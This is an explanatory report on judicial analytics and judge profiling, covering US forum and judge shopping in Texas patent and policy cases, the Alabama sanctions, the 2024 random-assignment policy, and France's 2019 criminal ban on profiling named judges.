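Most commercial tools report statistics on past cases and leave lawyers to make their own forecasts. LexisNexis's Lex Machina and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw show how often a judge has granted each kind of motion and how long cases take in that courtroom. Trellis provides similar statistics for American state trial courts, whose records are scattered among many local systems. In the ABA Journal, Victor Li describes a typical use, in which a lawyer looks up how a judge has ruled on motions to dismiss employment discrimination cases to get an idea of how the judge might rule on the next one. For patents, services such as Juristat and LexisNexis's PatentAdvisor report an examiner's grant rate and the usual number of office actions before a grant, which are similar to the measures Tu developed.

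These figures are as reliable as the underlying records, and a lawyer can check them. But they are raw rates, so the lawyer has to shrink them toward the average. Otherwise, a reader who sees that a judge granted nine of ten motions may expect a 90% chance of success.

Pre/Dicta, a New York company, goes further and predicts the ruling. Pre/Dicta (2023) says its system needs only a case number. It works from judges' biographies and past outcomes, and ignores the facts of the case and legal precedent. The company claims 85% accuracy across all 94 federal district courts on motions to dismiss, which ask a court to throw out a case at an early stage. LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023) notes that for four other kinds of motion, including summary judgment, the product gives likelihoods but does not predict the outcome. By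 2025 the product also estimated the chances of appeal and reversal, according to LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025).

The 85% accuracy figure comes from the company itself, which gives no baseline. If judges granted 70% of these motions, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time, and the product would improve on that by 15 percentage points. If judges granted half, the improvement would be 35 points. The measured accuracy would also depend on how the company counts the many motions that judges grant in part.

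According to LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), the company also says that accuracy falls by only three points for a newly appointed judge. In such cases, the system looks for patterns shared with similar judges. If so, nearly all of the product's accuracy comes from the parties, the court and the kind of person the judge is, and a judge's own past rulings add about three points. That contribution is close to the lower end of what Zambrano found in France.

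### What the record leaves out

Every profile is built from a judge's recorded decisions. Most civil disputes settle, and the parties decide whether to settle partly based on what they expect from the judge. This can hide the differences between judges that a profiler is looking for.

Settlements can hide the difference between a lenient judge and a strict one. Suppose claims range in strength from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every strength, and one judge upholds every claim above 30 while another upholds only those above 70. If all claims went to judgment, the judges would uphold 70% and 30% of them. But if the lawyers know both judges well and settle every claim except those within ten points of the judge's threshold, where the result is uncertain, each judge will uphold half of the remaining claims. Their records will look identical, even though a claim with a strength of 50 is certain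 to win before the first judge and lose before the second. The legal scholars Priest and Klein similarly predicted that litigated cases tend towards a 50% success rate. A profiler can detect the difference between the judges only by measuring the strength of each claim, which is the hardest feature to code.

Unpublished rulings cause a different distortion. A trial judge may deny a motion in one line and write a full opinion only when granting it. If the judge grants 40 motions with opinions and denies 60 without, a database of opinions will show a grant rate of 100%. Docket records, which list every order, avoid this problem but contain little about the reasons. Zambrano could not guarantee that the French database was complete and found gaps in some of the judges' records. Patent examiners' public records are also incomplete, because an American applicant who doesn't seek protection abroad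 can ask the office to keep the application secret. If that application fails, it never appears in public data, and the examiner looks more generous than they are.

Judges also change over time, so a profile that gives every past decision equal weight will lag behind, while one that uses only recent decisions will have little data. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* sets out several compromises for its profiles. One uses only the judge's latest clear position on each question. Another gives older opinions steadily less weight. A third assumes that the judge's philosophy drifts slightly at random between opinions, and updates the estimate after each one. All three reduce the effective size of the record, so a profile that adapts quickly needs more shrinkage towards the average.

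None of these methods can foresee a break from past patterns. *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* describes a model that trains on all asylum decisions up to the end of each year and predicts those of the next twelve months. Its accuracy dipped in the mid-2000s, and applicants from Congo in a single New York court accounted for 40% of the errors. The Second Congo War had ended in 2003. The judges in that court may have been applying the same standards as before while conditions in Congo changed, which would mean the forecasts failed even though the judges' habits were stable.

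## What do litigants and applicants do with a profile?

A lawyer who can predict how judges will decide may try to get a particular judge by choosing where to file, or to escape one by withdrawing a case and filing it again. Once a judge is assigned, the lawyer can tailor the argument to that person, or use the forecast to decide whether to settle or appeal. Filings are public, so there is good evidence about who chooses which judge. There is less evidence about the other uses, because nobody outside a law firm can tell whether a profile shaped a brief, and most settlements are confidential.

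### How a plaintiff can pick a judge

Several American courts can often hear the same dispute, and the law lets the plaintiff choose among them. Forum shopping means choosing a court because it seems likely to be favourable. Judge shopping means filing, refiling or withdrawing a case to get or avoid a particular judge. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of judge shopping, compares forum shopping to striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to putting chosen jurors on the panel.

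In some federal courts, a plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing where to file. Federal law lets each district court, or trial court, divide cases among its judges by its own rules. Many districts are split into divisions, each with its own courthouse, and some divisions have only one judge. In the Northern District of Texas, a plaintiff who files in Dallas is randomly assigned one of 11 judges, while a plaintiff who files in Amarillo is certain to get Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk (Courthouse News, 2024). In *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions*, the law professor Stephen Vladeck counted eight Texas divisions out of 27 in which one judge heard every new civil case. Vladeck told The Texas Tribune that these divisions exist for historical and geographical reasons, since remote parts of the state have few judges.

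A profile is worth much more to a plaintiff who can choose the judge. Suppose one of a district's 11 judges would grant a certain request 90% of the time and the other ten would grant it 40% of the time. A plaintiff who is assigned a judge at random has about a 45% chance, however good the profiles are, while one who can file in the first judge's division has a 90% chance. The French Constitutional Council had this kind of strategic choice of court in mind when it approved France's ban on profiling.

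### Patent suits in Marshall and Waco

The largest instance of judge shopping began in Marshall, a town of 23,000 people in the Eastern District of Texas. *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025) traces it to T. John Ward, who became the judge there in 1999. He handled patent cases quickly, and his court seldom ended them before trial or transferred them. Patent suits in the district rose from 32 in 2002 to more than 200 in 2006. By 2015 there were over 2,500, nearly half of the national total, and 1,686 of them went to Ward's successor, Rodney Gilstrap. To get Gilstrap, a plaintiff only had to select "Marshall" on the court's electronic filing system.

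Most of these plaintiffs were companies that own patents but make no products. In 2017 the Supreme Court made it harder for them to sue in Marshall by ruling that a patent owner must sue an American company either in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has a regular place of business and has infringed the patent. Defendants can also influence where they are sued, to a limited extent. Apple closed its two stores in the Eastern District so it would no longer have a place of business there.

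The suits moved to Waco, in the Western District of Texas, a district where nearly every large technology company has an office or a shop. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became Waco's only federal judge in 2018 and toured patent conferences inviting lawyers to file in his court. Plaintiffs filed five patent suits in Waco in the two years before he arrived and more than 2,000 in his first three years there. According to Goodwin's *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment System* (2022), the district's share of national patent filings grew from 3% in 2018 to 24% in 2021, with 23% assigned to Albright alone.

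Gugliuzza and Anderson argue that patent owners chose Albright's court more for his procedures than for his views on patents. He set fast schedules, rarely granted early motions that would end a case and was reluctant to send cases to other courts. Patent owners won 11 of the 21 jury trials he held up to May 2023, just over half, including one verdict for $2.18 billion. One patent lawyer told The Texas Lawbook that when Albright decided cases on the merits, he ruled for defendants at least 81% of the time, slightly more often than federal judges generally. That figure doesn't show whether he was neutral, because his procedures may have attracted weak claims that patent owners would not have risked elsewhere. If so, defendants should have won more often than usual before a neutral judge, and might have done so even before one who leaned towards patent owners.

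In July 2022 the chief judge of the Western District ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges. Fully random assignment would have given each judge about 8% of the Waco cases, but Albright still received between 36% and 65% in each of the first seven months, according to Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023). A major reason was an exception for cases related to ones he already had. Another order in 2024 required anyone who wanted to move a case to Albright to give a good reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). Albright later moved to Austin, which made him even harder to pick.

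The table compares shares of national patent filings in the last full year before the order and in 2025. The 2025 district figures come from Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. Albright's 2025 share is an estimate based on the roughly 130 cases Bloomberg Law counted in the year starting April 2025.

| Share of new US patent suits | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Albright | 23% | about 3% |
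| Western District of Texas | 24% | 11.5% |
| Eastern District of Texas | about 10% | 27.7% |
| Both Texas districts together | about 34% | about 39% |

The order ended Albright's dominance, but it did not spread patent suits around the country. Plaintiffs went back to Marshall, where Gilstrap received 19% of all new patent suits in 2025, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Because the order covers only Waco, others filed elsewhere in the Western District. Judge David Counts, who sits in another single-judge division of the district, now receives more patent suits than Albright did. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes a surge of patent suits in a Texas division that was already among the country's busiest courts. Unified Patents found that in the third quarter of 2026 the Eastern District drew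 53.7% of the suits brought by patent owners that make no products. Albright told Bloomberg Law in April 2026 that he would leave the bench at the end of August.

This concentration also harms other litigants, since a judge with a thousand patent cases has less time for everyone else's. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville studied how forum shopping affects people who can't choose their court when it becomes crowded. According to Gugliuzza and Anderson's account of the study, decision quality suffered among the judges who had shown a preference for patent cases.

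### Suits against federal policy in Amarillo

Unlike patent plaintiffs, who mostly wanted a procedure that would bring a good settlement, challengers of federal policy want a ruling. During the Biden administration, many of them took their cases to Kacsmaryk in Amarillo. He had been a lawyer for a religious liberty firm before President Trump appointed him. A group opposed to abortion opened an office in Amarillo months before it asked him to suspend federal approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, according to The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024). Choosing him got the challengers the ruling they wanted in 2023, but the drug stayed on the market while the government appealed. Its legal status remained uncertain for more than a year, until the Supreme Court threw the case out in June 2024 because the challengers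 had no standing to sue.

The state of Texas chose its courts with similar care. Casady (2022) reports a brief in which Vladeck analysed 28 suits that Texas had filed against the Biden administration. Texas filed 20 of them in federal courts within the state, and 19 of those went to Republican appointees. Some imbalance would arise by chance, because Texas has many such judges. But even if they made up three-quarters of the available judges, random assignment would give them at least 19 of the 20 suits only about once in 40 times. Texas could reduce the role of chance by filing in divisions with few judges. In an overlapping count by the ABA (2023), the main American lawyers' association, 18 suits went to appointees of the party opposed to the administration. Texas had filed seven of these in divisions with one judge and eight in divisions with two.

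Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) summarises a study by Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman of immigration policy cases under Biden and Trump. The study found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservative plaintiffs chose individual judges. One reason, the Brennan Center suggests, is that most single-judge divisions have conservative judges, so liberal plaintiffs have few opportunities to choose a favourable judge. The difference may therefore reflect which courts are available more than the scruples of the two sides.

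The party of the appointing president is a crude profile of a judge, and a lawyer who relies on it alone can be misled. In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2026) examined votes in cases against the second Trump administration's immigration policies. Trump's lower-court appointees were twice as likely to vote for the government as other Republican presidents' appointees, whose votes were statistically indistinguishable from those of Democratic appointees. Almost all of the difference came from judges aged 55 or younger, who may hope for promotion.

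The federal government now brings cases in the same courts. Fanone (2026), in *Trump's DOJ Lost in Five Cities. So It Found a Texas Courthouse*, cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department has steered major parts of its agenda to the Northern District of Texas, where Judge Reed O'Connor's name keeps coming up. The Federal Trade Commission has also drawn complaints of judge-shopping for suing a transgender health organisation in a Texas district known as friendly to conservatives, according to Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*.

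### The random-assignment policy of 2024

The obvious remedy is to pick the judge at random from the whole district. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, adopted a policy that district courts should do this for civil suits seeking a court order to block or compel enforcement of a law or policy throughout a state or the country. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* notes that the policy doesn't cover criminal and bankruptcy cases. It doesn't cover ordinary patent suits either, since the plaintiff wants damages from a company. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* offers broader advice on making it hard to predict which judge will get a case, such as having a single-judge division share its cases with judges elsewhere.

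The Judicial Conference's policy on random assignment of judges is not binding. Three days after the announcement, Van Tatenhove told judges in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (2024) that the policy should not be seen as impairing a court's authority or discretion. Three Republican senators had already written to every chief district judge urging them to ignore the policy, arguing that the statute leaves assignment to the district courts (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges*, 2024).

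The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to follow the policy. Its chief judge at the time, David Godbey, wrote on 29 March that "the consensus was not to make any change" (quoted in Common Dreams). Senator Chuck Schumer (2023) had pointed out, when he asked Godbey to act, that a chief judge can issue the orders that determine which judge hears which cases. O'Connor has since become chief judge, according to KERA News (2026), so one of the judges whom litigants seek out now has the power to end the practice. The Western District of Texas kept its random draw for Waco patent cases in 2024, but it had introduced that draw on its own, before the policy.

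In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect everyone in the country rather than only the people who sued. A friendly judge should be less valuable if the judge can no longer halt a policy nationwide. But on the limited evidence so far, Klerman and Klerman find that neither this decision nor the 2024 policy has curbed forum shopping or judge shopping. They recommend drawing judges at random from the whole country for cases of national importance.

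Democratic senators promoted a bill to curb judge shopping in April 2024, and a Republican senator has since introduced another, though court observers told Law360 that the Republican bill would make little difference (*GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*). Gugliuzza and Anderson want Congress to require random assignment among several judges in all district court cases. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) argues instead that partial reforms only move judge shopping around, and that the only workable answer may be to give both sides some power to choose the judge. The return to Marshall after the Waco order supports the claim about partial reforms, but it equally supports a rule that covers every division at once.

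### Withdrawing a case in Alabama

A plaintiff who draws an unwelcome judge may be able to drop the case and file it again. Under the federal rules of procedure, a plaintiff can usually withdraw a suit without anyone's permission until the defendant formally responds. In April 2022 two groups of lawyers tested how freely they could use this right.

Two groups challenged an Alabama law that banned certain medical treatments for transgender minors. One sued in the Northern District of Alabama, and the following Monday the other sued in the Middle District. Law Dork's *Alabama federal judges forced LGBTQ advocates into a long, secretive "inquiry"* describes how, after several transfers within a week, both cases reached Judge Liles Burke, a Trump appointee. Both groups then withdrew. Within days, some of the lawyers filed a new suit with new plaintiffs, which also went to Burke. In May 2022 he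 blocked part of the ban, although an appeals court later reversed him. The lawyers who had tried to avoid him had misjudged how he would rule at that stage.

A panel of three federal judges found that 11 of the 39 lawyers it examined had engaged in judge shopping, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers representing transgender plaintiffs face possible sanctions for alleged 'judge shopping'*. In February 2025 Burke, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, sanctioned three of them. He publicly reprimanded Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss for trying in bad faith to manipulate random assignment, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. He reprimanded Carl Charles and fined him $5,000 for misrepresenting to the panel a call he had made to another judge's chambers, and referred him to federal prosecutors. A grand jury indicted Charles that August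 for making a false statement. A court has since dismissed the indictment in a sealed order, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reports.

All three lawyers appealed the sanctions to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama. Seven law professors supported them in August 2025, arguing that no federal law forbids judge shopping, according to Law360. The Alabama judges defended the sanctions in December. In January 2026 Eagan and Doss replied that the judges were trying to "rewrite" the rules of procedure, according to Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. The outcome depends on whether a lawyer may use an unconditional right for a purpose that the court considers improper. If the purpose matters, courts will have to ask lawyers why they withdrew and inquire into their private conversations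 about strategy. If it doesn't, a plaintiff can reject at least one randomly assigned judge by paying a second filing fee.

A lawyer who files in Amarillo is certain to get the judge they chose and risks no penalty, because the court's own rules make the assignment. The sanctioned Alabama lawyers were removed from their case for trying to avoid one judge, though they had no guarantee of getting a better one. The difference in treatment depends on whether the plaintiff interferes with a random draw, and has little to do with how much control the plaintiff gains.

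### The argument over shopping

Defenders of forum shopping point out that the law creates the choice of court and somebody has to make it. A lawyer's duty is to the client, and Gugliuzza and Anderson quote the legal scholar Friedrich Juenger's warning that failing to choose an advantageous court "may amount to malpractice". Josh Blackman, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that judge shopping is nothing new. Some patent lawyers say plaintiffs chose Albright because he understood patent law and ran an efficient court. Peter Tong, his former clerk, told Bloomberg Law that being "fair, fast, and efficient" made Albright a target for lawyers who represent defendants.

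Critics object that shopping lets one side choose the result. In the same ABA Journal article, Alice Clapman of the Brennan Center calls the Texas suits "forum shopping on steroids" and argues that guaranteed access to a receptive judge encourages more extreme legal theories. Gugliuzza and Anderson argue that because only plaintiffs decide where to file, a judge who wants interesting cases has to please plaintiffs, and the procedures that please them impose extra costs on defendants.

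The duty to clients is a good defence of the lawyer who files in Amarillo, because refusing would only disadvantage one client while other lawyers carried on. But that duty gives courts no reason to keep a rule that allows this choice. Expertise is a better reason, at least for patents, but a court could preserve much of that expertise by assigning cases at random among several experienced judges. In his reply to O'Connor's public defence of the present system on The Volokh Conspiracy, Vladeck begins with Waco because the patent cases let readers consider the practice without taking a political side.

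### Has data added to shopping?

Judge shopping is older than legal analytics. A federal judge, Skelly Wright, called forum shopping "a national legal pastime" in 1967, and patent filings in Marshall had already grown sixfold by 2006, before Lex Machina became a company. Lawyers also didn't need a statistical model to find the judges they later favoured, because Albright advertised his interest in patent cases at conferences and Kacsmaryk's career was public knowledge.

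Thousands of plaintiffs in federal court have converged on a handful of famous judges. If statistical profiles were driving judge shopping, plaintiffs would probably have spread out as the tools improved, choosing little-known judges with favourable records on particular motions. Case assignment rules explain the concentration better than profiles do, since a profile is no help in judge shopping if nobody can select that judge. This evidence can't rule out a smaller effect among ordinary litigants, whose choices attract no attention.

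Data could matter more in some state courts. In California, for example, each side can usually remove one assigned judge from a case simply by swearing that the judge is prejudiced. The lawyer has a few days to decide whether the judge is worse than the likely replacement, and can use Trellis's statistics to compare them. No one knows whether lawyers who consult the statistics make better use of the challenge.

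So far, analytics has done more to expose judge shopping than to cause it. The law firm Goodwin took its figures on Albright's cases from the analytics service Lex Machina, and critics of the Waco court used such figures to argue for the 2022 order.

### Tailoring the argument

A lawyer who cannot choose the judge can still choose what to argue and how. The simplest method is to read the judge's opinions and quote them in the argument. A profile adds a record of which arguments have worked before that judge. A lawyer might lead with a procedural defect if the judge often dismisses cases for such defects, and with the facts if the judge rarely does.

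There is evidence from Waco that lawyers adapt to a judge in this way. A defendant in a patent case can ask the court early on to rule that the patent covers something no one may patent, such as an abstract idea. Albright was so unlikely to grant these motions that defendants in his court had "all but given up" on them, according to Gugliuzza and Anderson, even though the argument might have won elsewhere. This makes the judge's record less informative, because it no longer contains the weaker motions that he would have denied. Litigants also adapt to jurors. Samsung, a frequent defendant in Marshall, built an ice rink across the street from the federal courthouse.

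There is much less evidence that tailoring wins cases. Vendors of legal analytics advertise more persuasive briefs and a higher chance of success, but the only support for this is their own claims. Comparing the win rates of subscribers and non-subscribers would prove little, since large firms with good lawyers and rich clients buy more software. A convincing test would give profiles to a random half of the lawyers in similar cases and compare the results. The simulated Supreme Court arguments described earlier tested whether a model's questions were realistic, but didn't measure whether advocates who practised with it went on to win.

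### Deciding whether to settle or appeal

A profile can change the value of a case even if it contains no information about the merits. Suppose a company is certain that it would defeat a patent claim at trial, whichever judge heard it, but a full defence would cost $2 million. It could instead spend $200,000 on an early motion and would save the other $1.8 million if the motion succeeded. Before a judge who grants half of such motions, its expected cost is $1.1 million ($200,000 plus half of $1.8 million). Before a judge who grants one in ten, it is $1.82 million. The company should be willing to pay up to $720,000 more to settle if the case is before the second judge.

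Patent owners cared so much about procedure because it can affect what a case settles for. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite research showing that more than 80% of patent infringement cases settle, and they describe a common strategy of demanding less than the defendant would spend on fighting. Patent owners have taken thousands of suits to judges with favourable procedures, which is strong indirect evidence that those procedures get them better settlements. Direct evidence would require the settlement amounts, which the parties usually keep secret. Vendors also sell forecasts as a guide to settlement, but they have not published comparisons of their customers' settlement amounts with those of other litigants.

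A judge's record can also help a litigant decide whether to challenge a ruling. If Albright refused to move a case out of Waco, the defendant could ask the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, for an exceptional order overruling him immediately. From October 2020 to the end of 2022, the Federal Circuit granted such orders in more than 20 of his cases. In roughly the same period, all the other federal appeals courts together granted one in a dispute over venue. A defendant in Waco who knew this had good reason to try, although the chance of success also depends on how many petitions failed.

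### What a patent applicant can do about a strict examiner

Patent applicants can't choose their examiner and usually can't replace the one they get. But examination is a negotiation, so an applicant who learns that the examiner rarely grants patents can respond in several ways.

The cheapest response to a patent examiner's rejection is an interview, in which the applicant's lawyer talks to the examiner about what would make the application acceptable. If the examiner still refuses, the applicant can pay for another round of examination, appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, or abandon the application. The examiner's record helps with this choice. An examiner who grants most applications after four or five office actions is slow but persuadable, so another round may be worth the fee. If an examiner hardly ever grants anything but the board often overrules that examiner's rejections,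 an appeal is the better use of money. An applicant with a small budget and a marginal invention may do best to give up early.

Patent applicants can buy statistics on examiners from services such as PatentAdvisor and Juristat, including how often an examiner granted a patent after an interview or an appeal. A high grant rate after interviews doesn't prove that the interviews helped, because lawyers tend to request them when agreement is already close. Grant rates after appeals have a similar problem, because applicants mostly appeal when they think the examiner has made a clear mistake.

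The applicant can also keep seeking a patent on an invention by filing a continuation, a new application based on the same description. The continuation often goes back to the same examiner, but Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners grant more patents after a promotion. An applicant facing a strict junior examiner might therefore gain by waiting, though nobody has shown that applicants plan around promotions.

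Before filing, applicants can use profiles to steer an application towards examiners who grant more patents. The patent office sends each application to a group of examiners according to its technology, which it judges largely from the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. Software that makes online payments safer could go to a group that handles business methods, where patents have been hard to get, or to one that handles data security. A lawyer who knows the groups' grant rates can emphasise encryption and say little about payments. Vendors sell tools that predict which group a draft will reach, and the evidence that the method works comes from those vendors.

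Wording an application this way resembles forum shopping more than judge shopping, because the applicant selects a group and the office chooses the examiner. But the more specialised the examiners are within a group, the closer the applicant comes to choosing a particular one. Rewording the application also carries a risk that filing in Marshall does not. The claims set the limits of the patent, so an applicant who rewrites them to reach a lenient examiner may end up with a patent that no longer covers the most valuable part of the invention.

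## Why did France make it a crime to profile judges, and what has followed?

France has banned profiles of individual judges, while American courts have left them alone and responded to judge shopping by changing how they assign cases. Since March 2019, anyone who uses judges' names in published French judgments to analyse or predict how a particular judge decides has risked up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Before the ban, parliament had promised to put millions of judgments online, and a small website had shown what people could do with the judges' names in them. There is no known prosecution under the ban. In 2026 the government tried to remove the names from published judgments, but the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, stopped it.

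### The 2016 law and SupraLegem

French courts used to publish only a selection of their judgments, mostly those of legal interest. The Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016 introduced open data for court decisions, which meant publishing almost all of them, free and in a form that computers can process. Bertrand Louvel, then president of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, had called for this a few months earlier because he expected decisions to become more consistent and easier to predict once lawyers and judges could see the trends in them. Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of the same court, chaired a government working group on how the policy had turned out. In *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice*, Ludet (2025) quotes Louvel's interview and notes that the measure entered the bill as an amendment, with no study of its likely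 effects.

The website, SupraLegem, appeared in the same year but did not depend on the new law. Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer who wrote software in his spare time, had built a tool that scraped case law for the rare decisions the tax administration had lost. He then used it to test rumours that administrative judges treated immigration and asylum cases unevenly. He tells the story in *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, written under his online name, pommedeterresautee.

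A foreigner ordered to leave France can ask an administrative court to cancel the order. Benesty calculated how often each judge and chamber rejected these requests. The rates differed enormously between judges and stayed much the same from year to year. His later account describes the differences but doesn't repeat the figures. With Anthony Sypniewski, an engineer at Google, he turned the work into a free website that named the judges and linked each number to the decisions behind it.

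The stability of the rates is the most important part of the finding, because luck in the cases each judge drew would have made the rates vary from year to year. But stable rates can still reflect a stable difference in cases. A chamber that mostly hears people with no family in France may reject more requests every year than an equally strict one that mostly hears parents whose children live there. Benesty accepts that the gaps would point to a systemic problem only if they persisted after controlling for the mix of cases. As in Zambrano's study, panel rulings also make it harder to isolate each judge's rate.

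Practitioners disputed the method and the interpretation as soon as the figures came out. The judges' unions later submitted objections to a ministry inquiry, and Benesty summarises them in a second post, *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. One union of administrative judges complained that the site had sorted its members into judges for and against foreigners. It feared more requests to replace particular judges, and unreliable inferences about judges' leanings from sources such as social media. Another said the site stigmatised individuals and eroded trust. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), the largest union in the ordinary courts, worried that judges whose figures stood out would face pressure from the media, court managers and the promotion system.

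Most of these objections would apply even if the figures were accurate. Better statistics would have answered the complaint about crude labels, but a judge with an unusual record would feel more pressure if no one could dispute it. This helps explain why the unions wanted to prevent the comparisons rather than improve them.

No law prevented Benesty from naming judges in 2016. Emails, calls and opinion pieces began within hours, and Deloitte, his employer, didn't want to be involved in a controversy about "predictive justice". Sypniewski had to meet a Google committee about who owned the source code and whether the project might damage the company's reputation. The two men closed the site. Before publishing, they had sent their slides to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and received no answer. Benesty later learnt that the court's browser couldn't open the link. He believes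 that if the court had seen the slides, it would have asked him to remove the names, and that the matter might have ended there.

### The Cadiet report and amendment 1425

The justice ministry asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to work out how to publish judgments safely. His mission's report, the Ministère de la Justice's *L’open data des décisions de justice* (2017), warned that processing the judgments could lead to profiling. Deputies quoted that passage in a 2025 amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Art. premier n° CL2*. According to Benesty, the mission feared that scores for individual judges would let litigants target them, choose courts accordingly and run personal campaigns. It also thought that people would lose confidence in the courts if they believed results depended on the judge rather than the law. The report cited SupraLegem as an example.

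Benesty had told the mission that judges' names added nothing to his analysis. That is true of a tool for finding tax rulings, but an analyst comparing judges needs to know which rulings come from the same person. A code such as "Judge 17" would serve as well as a name. The code offers little protection if the original judgments are online with names, because anyone can look up a ruling and see who Judge 17 is.

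The unions disagreed about whether to publish the names. The USM and one of the administrative judges' unions opposed it. The Syndicat de la magistrature, another union in the ordinary courts, supported it because it believed judges should not hide. Ludet recalls that in 2017 most of those involved gave more weight to transparency than to the risks for judges.

Parliament took up the question in a large justice reform bill. By November 2018, a committee of the National Assembly had agreed that published judgments should normally include judges' names. Members of the governing party, La République en Marche, then proposed banning the use of those names for profiling. In *Amendement n° 1425*, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) argued that transparency should not lead to a ranking of judges. They didn't want anyone to be able to say that one judge was more severe than another, or ruled more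 often for women than for men.

Unlike a severe judge, who may be exercising lawful discretion, a judge who favours one sex may be breaking the law. The amendment made no exception for research that could expose such favouritism. The National Assembly adopted the amendment, and the ban became part of Article 33 of the law of 23 March 2019.

The same article requires courts to remove the names of parties and other private individuals, such as witnesses, before publication. They remove a judge's or clerk's name only if the president of the court concerned decides that disclosing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy. The ban came well before the first courts began publishing under the new system in September 2021.

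### What Article 33 prohibits

Article 33 prohibits reusing the identity data of magistrates and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The rule now appears in both the code for the ordinary courts and the code for the administrative courts.

*Identity data* mainly means the person's name. The French word *magistrat* covers prosecutors as well as judges, and registry staff are the clerks who manage a court's files. Article 33 doesn't list lawyers, so it doesn't stop anyone from ranking them by how often they win.

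*Reuse*, a term from public data law, means taking information that a public body has released and using it for a further purpose. It doesn't require publication, so a private spreadsheet can count. The rule applies to names in judgments that the courts have put online, so it seems not to cover someone who sits in a courtroom and keeps a tally by hand.

The ban covers *purpose or effect*, so it isn't limited to people who set out to rank judges. A company can't escape it simply by calling its product a research tool if the product compares judges in practice. But French criminal law generally requires intent for an offence this serious, so a court would have to decide how clearly the company must have foreseen that effect.

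*Analyse* is the broadest of the four verbs. It could cover a description of one judge's record that included no score, comparison with colleagues or forecast. The words "real or supposed" mean that a profile is unlawful whether or not it is accurate.

Article 33 applies the penal code's penalties for the unfair collection of personal data, which are up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. A court can add supplementary penalties, and the data protection regulator, the CNIL, can impose its own sanctions.

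Many reports, especially in English, have wrongly described the law as a ban on all judicial statistics or all legal analytics. Benesty thinks statistics by court, chamber, subject or period remain lawful. The table shows how the law's wording applies to some common activities.

| Activity | Position under Article 33 |
|---|---|
| Publishing rejection rates for named judges, as SupraLegem did | Prohibited |
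| Selling forecasts of how a named judge will rule | Prohibited |
| Citing a published judgment along with the judge's name | Lawful |
| Comparing courts, chambers, subjects or periods | Lawful, with some doubt about very small courts |
| Forecasting a result from the facts and the law, without the judge's identity | Lawful |
| Academic research on individual judges under pseudonyms | Disputed |
| A law firm's private count of one judge's published rulings | Disputed, though the wording appears to cover it |

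The doubt about small courts arises because a court's statistics can describe a single judge. If only one judge in a town's court hears eviction cases, the court's eviction rate is that judge's eviction rate. An analyst who never used a name has a good defence, since the ban applies only to the reuse of identity data, but anyone in the town could work out whose practices the figure describes.

### The Constitutional Council's decision

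French members of parliament can ask the Constitutional Council to review a law before it takes effect, and a group of conservative deputies used this power to challenge the profiling ban. They argued that knowing more about how judges rule would make litigants more equal, so the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the constitutional challenge to the ban in three short paragraphs of its *Décision n° 2019-778 DC du 21 mars 2019* (2019). It said parliament wanted to prevent people from using personal data in judgments to profile judges and clerks, which could lead to pressure on them or to strategic choices of court that would distort the working of the justice system. The Council found that the ban made no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties to a case.

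With this reasoning, the Council answered the deputies' argument only in a formal sense. The ban treats all litigants alike, because none of them may use the names for profiling. But a lawyer who appears before the same judge every week learns the judge's habits without any data, while someone who goes to court once in a lifetime does not. The deputies argued that published statistics would narrow this gap, and the Council did not discuss that point.

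The Council also did not discuss free expression or academic freedom. The deputies had invoked freedom of expression only against a different part of the law, which governs how outsiders obtain copies of judgments. For the profiling ban, the Council added its usual statement that the provision breached no other constitutional requirement.

The Council declared constitutional only the first sentence of the rule, which contains the prohibition. The second sentence sets the penalties, so someone facing prosecution could probably still ask the Council whether five years in prison is a proportionate punishment for publishing a table of accurate figures.

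### Research, law firms and the absence of prosecutions

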